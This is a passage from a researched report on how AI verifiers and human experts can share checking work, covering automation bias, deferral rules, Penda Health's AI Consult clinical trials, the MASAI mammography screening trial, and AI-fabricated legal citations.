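A new tool can create new errors if the verifier uses it badly. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to three databases, it caught 97% of false references, up from 84%, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of genuine ones, up from 41%. It tended to flag a reference if even one database had no record of it. The researchers recommend flagging a reference when it is missing from all the databases, and sending it to a person when it is missing from only one. Their two-stage system, described earlier, also caught 97% of the false references when GPT-5.1 was the second stage, but wrongly flagged only 4% of the genuine ones. They had developed the first stage, a rule-based checker, alongside the test, so the system may perform less well elsewhere.

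Sending a whole class of items to an expert can take less work than it sounds. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed errors are among 600 statements about part-time staff that the verifier passed. If experts review all 600 and catch 80% of those errors, they prevent 32, at about 19 reviews each. Lowering the threshold for everything would take ten times as many reviews per error prevented. This saving depends on the pattern also appearing in a new batch.

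The team should test every repair on new cases, because it designed the repair around errors it had already found. The test should include correct items and the types of error the verifier caught before the repair, since a change that helps it catch one type may make it worse at catching another.

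## Dividing the checking between verifier and expert

The number of errors that get through also depends on how the verifier and the expert divide the checking. The expert can read only the flagged items, read everything and then look at the flags, or read everything with the flags already showing. Or the verifier and the expert can check separately, and another person can settle their disagreements.

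### What each arrangement catches

In the invented month of 10,000 statements, 500 are wrong (N = 500). At the high threshold, the verifier flags 350 of these (sensitivity s = 0.7) and 285 correct statements. Suppose the expert finds 70% of the errors when reading everything unaided (e = 0.7) and accepts 80% of the verifier's correct flags (a = 0.8). The table uses these symbols.

| Arrangement (invented example) | Errors caught | Work | Typical failure |
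|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | N × e = 350 | 10,000 readings | The expert overlooks errors in a long, mostly correct batch |
| Expert reads only flagged items | N × s × a = 280 | 635 readings | Nobody sees the 150 errors the verifier passed |
| Expert reads everything, then sees the flags | N × [e + (1 − e) × s × a] = 434 | 10,000 readings, 390 second looks | The expert reads less carefully because the flags will follow |
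| Expert sees the flags first, then reads everything | N × [s × a + (1 − s) × u] = 385 | 10,000 readings | The expert skims whatever the verifier passed |
| Both work separately, a third person settles disagreements | N × [s × e + r × (s × (1 − e) + e × (1 − s))] = 413 | 10,000 readings, at least 495 decisions by the third person | Errors that both miss never reach the third person |

Here u is the share of errors the verifier misses that the expert finds when the flags are visible (0.7), and r is the share of disputed errors that the third person recognises (0.8).

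The figure of 434 assumes that the expert and the verifier miss errors independently. The expert finds 350 errors and misses 150. The verifier flags 70% of those 150, or 105, and the expert accepts 80% of these flags, or 84. If the verifier flags only 40% of the errors the expert missed, because both tend to miss the same ones, the total falls to 350 + 150 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 398.

Careless reading does more damage. If the expert relies on the verifier to flag errors later and finds only 40% of them unaided, the pair catches 200 + 300 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 368 errors, just 18 more than a careful expert would catch alone. If the verifier also flagged fewer than 62.5% of the 300 errors this expert missed, the pair would catch fewer than the careful expert alone.

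An expert who sees the flags first gets one look at each flagged error instead of two, so in the table the expert catches 80% of them. The number of other errors caught depends on how well the expert reads the passed statements. At u = 0.4 the expert catches 340 errors in total, again fewer than when working alone. An expert who stops reading the passed statements catches 280.

Having a third person settle disagreements catches 21 fewer errors than showing the expert the flags afterwards, because the third person wrongly overrules the expert on 20% of the 105 errors that only the expert found. But the third person can also stop the expert from changing correct statements, a benefit the table does not include.

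Reading only the flags catches the fewest errors but takes about a sixteenth of the work. At the low threshold, it would catch 360 errors in 2,350 readings, slightly more errors than the expert finds alone in 10,000. This holds only if the extra false alarms don't make the expert less careful. Having the expert read everything and then see the high-threshold flags would catch 74 more errors than this but take about 8,040 more readings, or 109 per additional error. If missing an error is as bad as doing 100 extra readings, the two arrangements are roughly equal in value.

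Reading only flagged statements may also change the expert's standards, since 55% of them are wrong, compared with 5% of all statements. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns of this effect when AI sorts mammograms by risk before radiologists read them.

### Following a wrong flag and trusting a wrong pass

Automation bias takes two forms, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. An expert makes an error of commission by changing a correct statement because the verifier flagged it, and an error of omission by accepting an incorrect statement because the verifier passed it.

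The table above omits errors of commission, which can be serious. If the expert follows 10% of false flags, the high threshold would introduce about 29 new errors while catching 280 existing ones. The low threshold, with its 1,900 false flags, would introduce 190 while catching 360.

Both forms of the bias may have affected the radiologists in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists read mammograms already marked by a first reader, either an AI system or another radiologist. They found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, and let a false alarm stand in 201 of the 394 readings where the first reader had raised one. Some of these mistakes would have happened without any marks, so the counts don't measure the bias itself.

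The radiologists were not especially deferential to AI. Controlling for whether the first reading was correct, their odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. Their correction rate also rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when they knew the first reader was AI. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (81% against 85%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did.

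*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

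Other studies find weaker effects, and the difference seems to depend partly on who takes part. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where domain experts did a task from their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. An expert should therefore be able to dismiss a flag as easily as accept it.

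### When a team beats its better member

In most experiments, AI improves people's performance, but the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

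The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the experiments included two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to distrust the AI.

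Newer AI has not removed the gap between human-AI pairs and their better member. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023. But the review team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers experiments with generative AI. It again finds that pairs do better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better member (by 0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers.

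Some recent experiments do report that people and AI together outperform either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who used a language model to help decide how much stock to order did about 10% better than people alone or the model alone, whichever did better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants were more likely to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's when the AI's confidence separated the answers better.

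A gain from combining the expert and the verifier is less likely when their information overlaps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a person who combined all the information perfectly would always improve on the AI. People who ignore the overlap count the same evidence twice, so a sufficiently accurate AI does better without them. In an interview with MIT IDE, the economist Alex Moehring suggests training AI to focus on information that people aren't already using. For a verifier, this would mean choosing checks that experts tend to skip, which could keep the total in the running example near 434 instead of letting it fall to 398.

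An organisation should measure the expert alone, the verifier alone and the two together on the same labelled cases, because no general formula for combining two opinions can replace this test. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, without further assumptions, the only reliable rule is in effect to follow the same party every time, except perhaps in obvious cases.

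### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

A confidence threshold sends a case to the expert when the verifier is unsure, even if the expert would do no better. Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate both parties' chances of being right on each case. Write q for the expert's chance of judging the case correctly, v for the verifier's, L for the loss from a wrong verdict and c for the cost of a review. The case should go to the expert when

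(q − v) × L > c

Suppose avoiding one wrong verdict is worth 10 expert reviews. If the expert has a 75% chance of being right on a case and the verifier has a 60% chance, the case should go to the expert, because the 0.15 improvement is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 reviews and takes only one. If the expert's chance were 65%, the improvement would be worth only 0.5 reviews, so the verifier should keep the case despite its low confidence.

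In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a simple way to divide the checking. An AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and was right on 87.7%, while the majority vote of online workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

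Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, took account of how people respond to the AI. They showed 1,501 online participants statements based on Wikipedia, each with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, and measured how often people were right at each estimate. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have meant guessing. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and leave the rest to people. A second experiment with 2,000 participants tested five arrangements.

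| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, shown the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, shown one of three levels of estimate | 72.5% |
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, so nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases. Showing people the estimate on the cases they handled added almost nothing. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar reached a similar conclusion in an experiment with radiologists, where the best design gave most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone and rarely had a radiologist work with AI assistance.

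An organisation can do the same with its reference set by grouping the cases by error score, having experts judge them without seeing the labels, and comparing the experts' accuracy with the verifier's in each group. These experts must not be the ones who set the labels, or they would be scored against their own earlier judgments.

The comparison between verifier and expert goes out of date because people change. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, unaided workers improved from 75% to 83% with practice. Agarwal and colleagues found that people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was undecided. The organisation should therefore measure an expert's accuracy in the arrangement it plans to use.

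### What to show the expert

The source passage is the safest thing to show. Jain and colleagues gave different groups of workers different parts of the AI's output on the 280 uncertain sentences. The table shows how often the workers were right when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What workers saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
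| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |

Showing workers only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made workers follow it whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when workers who saw the evidence judged the uncertain sentences, up from 89.3% when unassisted workers did. Practice may explain part of this improvement, since the unassisted judgments came from an earlier round. In a later round, sending the uncertain sentences to unassisted workers gave 90.3% accuracy. Evidence no longer helped in that round, and showing workers everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate.

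Findings on written reasons are mixed. The 2024 review found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The 2026 update found that people improved more when the AI gave an explanation, but it describes such comparisons as exploratory. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task unaided. A reason such as "the policy requires form B, and the answer omits it" meets this condition because the expert can look for the form, but a general statement that the answer seems incomplete does not.

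A precise score seems to add little. In the second table above, showing one of three levels worked as well as showing the full estimate. Levels also avoid implying that the score is a probability, which it may not be.

Experts can record their own verdict before seeing the verifier's flag, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. This requires a full reading of each item, so it suits high-risk work better than routine checking. When experts read only flagged items, an item's presence in the queue already reveals the verifier's verdict. Mixing in some unmarked passed items would make that clue less reliable and let experts catch a few of the errors the verifier missed.

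### The last word and the record of overrides

In over 95% of the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, a person made the final decision. This works well when the person is the better judge, but a single expert can dismiss a correct warning. In the running example, an expert who reads only the flags wrongly dismisses 70 of the 350 flagged errors.

A second expert could reread the dismissed flags. If the first expert dismissed all 285 false alarms along with the 70 real errors, there would be 355 flags to reread. A second expert who recognised 80% of the errors would recover 56, at about six reviews each. The errors that fooled the first expert are probably harder than average, but recovering even 20% of them would take only about 25 reviews per error. Requiring a second expert to sign off on dismissals is therefore worthwhile wherever catching an error is worth 100 reviews, and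 the requirement could apply only to serious flags, such as a wrong dose.

The record of each override should include the verifier's verdict, score and version, the expert's final verdict and a short reason. If the expert judged the item before seeing the flag, the record should also include that first verdict, because it shows whether the flag helped. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice moved them across a 25% cutoff in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and replacing a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. The final answers alone wouldn't have shown that the advice caused more of these errors than it fixed.

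The share of flags that experts dismiss is also informative, but it must be compared with the share that are false alarms. At the high threshold, 45% of flags are false alarms, so a perfect expert would dismiss 45%. A rate near zero would suggest that the expert accepts flags without checking them. Managers would encourage this if they treated every dismissal as a mistake.

### Letting the verifier decide alone

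If the verifier is more accurate than the expert on some class of items, involving the expert may add cost and errors. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen in their task with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than GPT-4o. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people saw its estimates and made every decision, predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division would still send people 13.9% of statements, but would improve on Sol alone by only 0.4 percentage points. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's, and the participants were not professional fact-checkers.

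One objection to letting a verifier act alone is that someone has to answer for the result. Courts, for example, hold lawyers responsible for what they file, whatever tool they used. But a signature doesn't show that anyone checked the work. According to a commentary on Mondaq, reviewers short of time tend to accept what they expected to find, and human review is the slowest and most expensive control. A manager can instead take responsibility for letting the verifier act alone, including for the tests that justified it and the arrangements for correcting mistakes. Where the law or the person affected requires a human judgment, the expert needs enough time to make one, even if average accuracy would be higher without that judgment.

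The verifier may be better than the expert only on the kinds of failure somebody has measured. An expert who reads a whole discharge note can notice a problem that isn't in any error category, but a verifier with a high score on the reference set may miss it every time. Jain and colleagues add that text written to exploit an AI's weaknesses may be less likely to fool people, though their experiments didn't test this. Measured accuracy can also understate how well a verifier performs. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of Sol's supposed mistakes and found that 12 came from incorrect or ambiguous labels.

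The case for letting the verifier act alone is therefore strongest for narrow, repetitive checks where mistakes are found quickly and are easy to reverse. For example, a verifier could confirm that an answer about leave gives the right number of weeks, while answers about unusual employment histories still go to an expert. Experts should also continue to judge a random sample of the cases the verifier decides alone, without seeing its verdicts, since otherwise nobody would notice if it stopped being more accurate than the experts.

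## Verifiers alongside clinicians

Penda Health's AI Consult tool shows clinicians green, yellow and red alerts. Two large studies have compared clinicians who use it with colleagues who don't. In both, doctors who reviewed the notes found fewer faults in those written with the tool. Only the second study was designed mainly to measure the effect on patients, and it didn't show that patients did better.

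### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a first month of adjustments, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. These figures imply that about 49% of visits had treatment errors with the tool, compared with 57% without it.

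OpenAI funded the study, employed seven of its 18 authors and chose the raters. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29, but random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one. A more serious limitation is that the raters saw only the written record, so they couldn't distinguish a clinician who never asked a question from one who asked but didn't record the answer. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may explain some of the biggest improvement, a 32% drop in history-taking errors.

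### Why clinicians ignored the red alerts

Penda also ran the tool in *shadow mode* for the clinicians who didn't have access to it. The software sent their notes to the model and stored its verdicts without showing them to the clinicians. Penda could then count the alerts these clinicians would have received and see how often they fixed the problem anyway.

The main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last verdict on any part of the record was red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and gets a red alert. If she removes the drug, the model checks the record again and will probably return yellow or green, but if she acknowledges the alert and keeps the prescription, the visit is left in red.

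At first, clinicians with the tool left 35% to 40% of visits in red, about the same as those in shadow mode, so the alerts were changing very little. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important they were. The software also slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and some alerts didn't appear reliably. Some clinicians wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, when it was too late to act on the advice.

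Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, and colleagues who used the tool well coached the others. Penda also showed each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in shadow mode. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% afterwards. Because Penda made these changes at around the same time, the study can't show which mattered most.

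A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or just by adding a sentence to the notes, and ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate may encourage the second. The ratings show some sign of this. GPT-4.1 found a 22% reduction in treatment errors when it rated the notes, while physicians found a 13% reduction. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that suit a language model. But the physicians also found fewer errors, so the improvement wasn't only in how the notes looked to a model.

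Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first verdict on any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in shadow mode it stayed between 45% and 50%. However, the clinicians who ignored the most alerts didn't improve, and were ignoring more of them by the end of the study.

### What happened to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of family physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient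 had returned with the same symptoms or the clinician had missed a diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

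The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted result favours it, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw rates partly reflect where the clinicians worked. The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but a result that changes direction because of it deserves more caution than one that doesn't.

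### How notes can improve without a visible change in outcomes

The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and again preferred those written with the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it. There are several ways to reconcile this with the main result.

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. If the tool prevents 13% of treatment errors, as in the earlier study, and every treatment failure results from such an error, failures would fall only from 2% to 1.74%. Under the trial's assumptions about clustering and statistical power, detecting that drop would take about 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gives a similar figure of 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This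 AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

Many errors don't lead to treatment failure within two weeks. A patient with a viral infection usually recovers even after an unnecessary antibiotic, and untreated high blood pressure rarely causes symptoms that soon. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading sign of error. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines did so, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge their care partly by whether they get the medicine they expected.

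The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Among feverish patients in the trial, clinicians used antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool didn't lead to more new diagnoses of high blood pressure either. These groups were fairly small, but neither result shows the improvement that reviewers saw in the notes.

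A study in Nigeria found a similar gap between the judgments of reviewers who read the records and clinicians who saw the patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics write a care plan, read a language model's feedback and revise the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions in random order without being told which was which. For 59 selected patients, academic doctors also rated both versions from the written records. The share of plans in which the academic doctors found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. By the treating physicians' ratings, it was only 4 points lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

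The academic doctors had more training, so they may have recognised benefits that the physicians missed. Most of the difference seemed to concern patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The physicians may have doubted that these patients would follow the advice, or thought it didn't address the reason for the visit. Either way, a verifier that reads only the notes is likely to look better to reviewers who also read only the notes.

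Finally, the trial may have underestimated what the tool can do. It began in the same network four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool's alerts. The researchers also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas in 2025 Penda had coached clinicians and ranked them against each other. The trial therefore measured the tool's effect when clinicians were free to ignore it, and many of them did.

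### What a review of red alerts leaves out

The panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated the advice in 918 (92%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It rated 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest as neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought clinicians were justified in following or not following the advice in only 28.4% of cases.

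Clinicians did not fully follow the advice in 805 cases, and the panel judged 716 decisions unjustified. Even if all 195 cases of full compliance were among those 716, the panel judged at least 521 of the 805 departures unjustified. This suggests that the clinicians should have followed the tool more often. But the panel again judged from the record, and clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not write down.

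An alert can also be rated "safe and appropriate" without being worth an interruption. Advice to record a patient's temperature, for example, is safe but may not change the treatment. The 92% is therefore not the tool's precision, which is the share of red alerts that pointed to a real and serious error.

The review can't show how many errors the tool missed, because it didn't include visits without a red alert. The 2025 study gives some idea of the number. Its physicians rated visits from both groups, and the table shows how often they found an error for each final verdict the tool gave on that part of the record.

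| Final verdict | Diagnostic error | Treatment error | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours separate riskier visits from safer ones for diagnosis and treatment, but not for the choice of tests. Physicians still found an error in a third of the visits where the tool rated the treatment green. Some of these errors were probably minor or open to dispute, given how little the raters agreed, but others were serious. In one case that staff reported as a safety concern, the tool failed to suggest an alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

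Penda added the green checkmark because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The checkmark solves that problem, but clinicians can easily read it as "this treatment is right". A neutral message such as "check finished, no alert" would let them move on without suggesting that the treatment is right. Measuring how many errors the tool misses would require a blind audit of green and yellow visits, of the kind described earlier.

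### When the advice is wrong

Clinicians who ignore good advice may still follow bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get AI Consult's advice. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of these (58%) the final notes at least partly reflected it. The clinician's original notes posed a risk to the patient in 547 visits, but the tool's advice reduced that risk in only 118 (22%).

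These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians prefer bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the tool had mostly failed to correct a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan. The figures are still worrying, because a second opinion that endorses a mistake may make the clinician less likely to reconsider it.

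The Nigerian study is better evidence on this point, because health workers wrote down their plans before they saw any advice. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. The workers adopted about 37% of the changes toward the physician's plan and 34% of the changes away from it, based on Abaluck and colleagues' figures. They had been trained to treat the feedback as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with, but they hardly distinguished between the two kinds of change.

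The physician's plan wasn't always right, so some suggestions that departed from it may have been good. The comparison also relied on GPT-5 to classify the suggestions. But laboratory tests, which don't depend on the physician's opinion, gave similar results. After reading the feedback, workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, and only one was positive.

The workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half of them said at the end of the study that it had made errors. Reporting an error required a written explanation, which probably discouraged them. An organisation that relies on clinicians to report bad advice should make reporting it as easy as accepting it, and should also check a sample of the advice.

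Both studies relied on reviewers to decide which advice was wrong, because neither included deliberately wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues did include it in the experiment described earlier, and even very experienced radiologists became much less accurate. Together, the three studies suggest that having a clinician make the final decision is weak protection against a verifier's mistakes, especially when the clinician has less training than the people who designed the checks.

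### Breast screening: a score that decides how many people look

A verifier can also help without interrupting anyone. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which images need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

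The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The threshold therefore determined only whether a second radiologist read an examination. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 eligible women to this arrangement or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

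In an interim analysis, the AI arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%. We would expect this if about a tenth of examinations scored 10, since there would then be 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They measure what screening missed, though some are new tumours that nobody could have seen earlier. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the two rates, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the sensitivity and specificity. The cancer counts in the table are calculated from these figures.

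| MASAI trial | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. ReachMD reports that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just inside the 20% limit, so the trial met its goal, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

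Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them earlier may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and we can't tell from these results which are which. The rise in sensitivity is ambiguous for the same reason, because each extra cancer found raises it whether or not the woman benefits.

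The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the result came from the risk score and how much from the marks. An organisation that adopted only the score might save as much reading time but find fewer cancers.

MASAI measured the verifier's misses much better than the AI Consult trial did. It tracked later cancer diagnoses among women with a clear result, whatever score the AI had given them. This is possible because a missed breast cancer is usually diagnosed eventually, whereas an unnecessary antibiotic may leave no trace.

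### What the rules require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a system like the one in MASAI is a regulated device even if clinicians can review the basis for its scores.

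The EU has no equivalent exemption. Its medical device rules cover software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and an outside body usually has to assess it. The EU AI Act classes AI that needs such an assessment as high-risk. The Act requires that the people overseeing these systems can interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override a result. These duties don't apply yet. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

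A good alert gives the clinician something to check. OpenAI describes a patient whose clinician had diagnosed only tonsillitis. The alert cited blood test results that suggested anaemia: a haemoglobin level of 9.9 and unusually small red blood cells. The clinician could confirm this by looking at the results, and added the diagnosis.

But clinicians who can check advice may not do so. The Nigerian health workers could read the model's feedback and had instructions to question it, yet they followed good and bad suggestions at nearly the same rate. So meeting the legal standard is not evidence that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

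### When to interrupt

Interruptions take time from patients. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. If the tool caused the whole difference, avoiding one treatment error took about 48 minutes of clinicians' time (3.4 extra minutes per visit × 13.9 visits per error avoided), though the same time also helped to avoid other errors. That is worthwhile if the error is a dangerous drug, but not if it is a missing detail in the notes. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool may add much less time once clinicians are used to it.

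The number of alerts matters too. At the start of the 2025 study, 45% of visits produced a red verdict on the first check of some part of the record. A Penda clinician told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. At that pace, two or three visits an hour would trigger a pop-up. Before turning on pop-ups, an organisation can run the verifier in shadow mode, count the alerts it would have shown, and have clinicians judge whether each one would have been worth stopping for.

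An interruption should come while the clinician can still easily change the plan. Penda first considered checking the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so the tool checks the record section by section.

Alerts about less urgent problems can wait until the clinician chooses to look at them. The same clinician described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Reading the alert was optional, and a clinician with a full waiting room might not have read it.

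For a short list of emergencies that are too dangerous to depend on one person's response, the alert should also go to a second clinician who can reach the patient before they leave. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Sending every unresolved red alert to a second clinician would be impractical, since even with coaching about one visit in five was left in red.

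## Verifiers alongside lawyers

A false citation stays in the court file, where the judge and the opposing lawyer can look it up, whereas an error in a clinical note may leave no trace. By November 2026, courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

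These figures don't show how common legal errors are, because the database counts decisions, not filings. It also covers mainly the kind of error that is easiest to prove. A judge may not comment on a brief that cites a real case for something the court never held.

### What software can settle

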